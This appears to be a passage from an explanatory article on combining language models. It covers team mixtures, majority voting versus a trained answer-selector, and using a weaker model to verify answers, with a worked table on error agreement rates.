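Mixing models reduced errors in the Fermi problems, but by less than choosing a better model did. A team of five different models with similar accuracy had an error 6.6% smaller than the average error of five teams that each used only one of those models. It was not reliably better than a team of copies of its best member. In calculated results for 4,928 mixtures, none did significantly better than a team of copies of gpt-oss-20b, the most accurate model. Across mixtures of five models, the team's error depended almost entirely on how accurate its members were (a correlation of 0.98), and hardly at all on how similar their errors were.

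Votes between small models can have the same problem. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, polled Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B on questions from four benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. A majority vote scored 3.5 percentage points lower than the best single model, presumably because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Kallem then trained a program to choose among the three answers, using features such as how similar the answers were, how confident each model was and which model wrote each answer. This program scored 4.6 points higher than the best model and 8.1 points higher than the vote, and it chose fewer false answers on TruthfulQA.

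The program needed 800 questions with known answers from each benchmark for training and tuning. The test covered 200 questions per benchmark, so the gain over the best model was about 37 more correct answers out of 800 test questions. Kallem also reports using 1,000 TruthfulQA questions, but that benchmark has only 817, so its result needs confirmation before anyone relies on it.

These experiments used panels to produce a better answer. A panel that only decides whether to show the first model's answer has an easier task, and a less accurate second model can be good enough for it. Suppose a small model answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 right. In one version of the check, it answers every question again, gets the same 300 right and repeats its wrong answers 46% of the time, the lower estimate for invented package names. In the other two versions, a weaker model answers the questions and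 gets only 200 of those 300 right. (All figures except the 46% are assumptions.)

| Source of the second answer | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Right, among answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, 46% of errors match | 300 | 322 | 48% |
| Weaker model, 20% of errors match | 200 | 140 | 59% |
| Weaker model, 2% of errors match | 200 | 14 | 93% |

With the weaker model as the verifier, the user loses 100 right answers, but the answers that remain are more reliable, especially if the weaker model rarely repeats the first model's errors. This may be why weak verifiers helped in the experiments by Xue and colleagues. A verifier still has to get a reasonable number of the same questions right, because a model that is almost always wrong would confirm hardly anything.

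Choosing models with different developers and base models is a sensible starting point, but the example of Palmyra and text-unicorn shows that these differences can be misleading. Measuring the error agreement rate directly, on open questions like those users will ask, is safer. If the answers match in 20 of 200 cases where both models are wrong, the rate is about 10%, give or take 4 points. Reading the 20 matching answers can also reveal default answers that the two models share, which the app can then withhold.
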